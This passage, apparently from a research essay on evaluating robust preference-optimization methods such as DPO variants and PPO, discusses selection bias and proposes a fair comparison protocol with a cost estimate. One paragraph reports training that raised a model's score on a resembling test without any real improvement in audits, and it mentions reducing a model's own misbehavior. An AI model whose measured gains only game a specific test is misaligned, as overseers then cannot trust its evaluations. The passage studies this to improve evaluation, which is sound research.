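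Choosing the best result also exaggerates it. Suppose three radii are equally good and their scores vary only by chance. The highest of the three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. Given the variation between seeds that Li measured for DPO in the five-seed experiment, this would add about 1.9 points to the score of a method with no real advantage. Plain DPO's score isn't inflated this way if the researchers run it at a single default setting.

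Training data can be too close to the test in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled one of their tests improved the models' scores on that test, but separate audits found no matching improvement. Less direct training, in which a model learned to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, transferred better and reduced the model's own misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas almost to zero. The researchers could not have told which kind of training produced a general change in behavior if they had relied on one test.

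### A protocol for a fair comparison

A comparison that avoids these problems is feasible with existing methods and data. One possible design would compare ten methods: supervised fine-tuning, plain DPO, Dr.DPO, KLDPO, WDPO, TPO, χPO, PEPO, PPO with a single reward model, and PPO with an ensemble of reward models. Supervised fine-tuning and plain DPO are the baselines for testing whether a robust method improves on standard training. PPO with a single reward model is the control for the ensemble.

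1. All ten start from the same models and use the same prompts and preference pairs. There should be two starting models from different families, at least one of them with 7 billion parameters or more. The researchers test both models before preference training, so that they can report gains as well as final scores.

2. Each method gets the same number of trial settings, for example the 24 combinations that Gorbatovski and colleagues used as a minimum. The researchers choose among them using validation data from the training distribution and, if they wish, one practice shift.

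3. The final shifts stay unseen until every setting is fixed. They should include a new domain and a change in preferences, since a method may handle one and fail on the other. To test the shift in the policy's own answers, the researchers also continue training past the usual stopping point and report quality against KL divergence.

4. Every method runs with the same nine random seeds. The design has nine planned comparisons: eight with plain DPO, and one between the two versions of PPO. The corrected threshold is therefore 0.05/9, or 0.0056. Nine is the smallest number of seeds for which an exact test can pass it, because $2/2^9$ is 0.0039 and $2/2^8$ is 0.0078. Even then, a method passes only if it wins with every seed, so more seeds would be better.

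5. Two judges from unrelated model families grade the answers, and neither should have labelled the training pairs. People grade a sample, and a program checks any answers that it can verify. The researchers report each judge's ranking separately and treat a lead as established only if both judges find it.

6. The results include helpfulness, the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests that the policy refuses. They also include accuracy for the worst-served group and each method's performance without any shift, which shows the price of its protection.

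This design needs 240 tuning runs and 90 final runs for each starting model, or 660 runs for two models. Li's 240 or so runs took about 235 H100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. At that rate, the full comparison would cost about $1,900. This estimate may be low because Li's runs were short and mostly used small models, and it leaves out the judges and the extra computation for PPO and ensembles. But even at ten times the rate, the training would cost less than $20,000.
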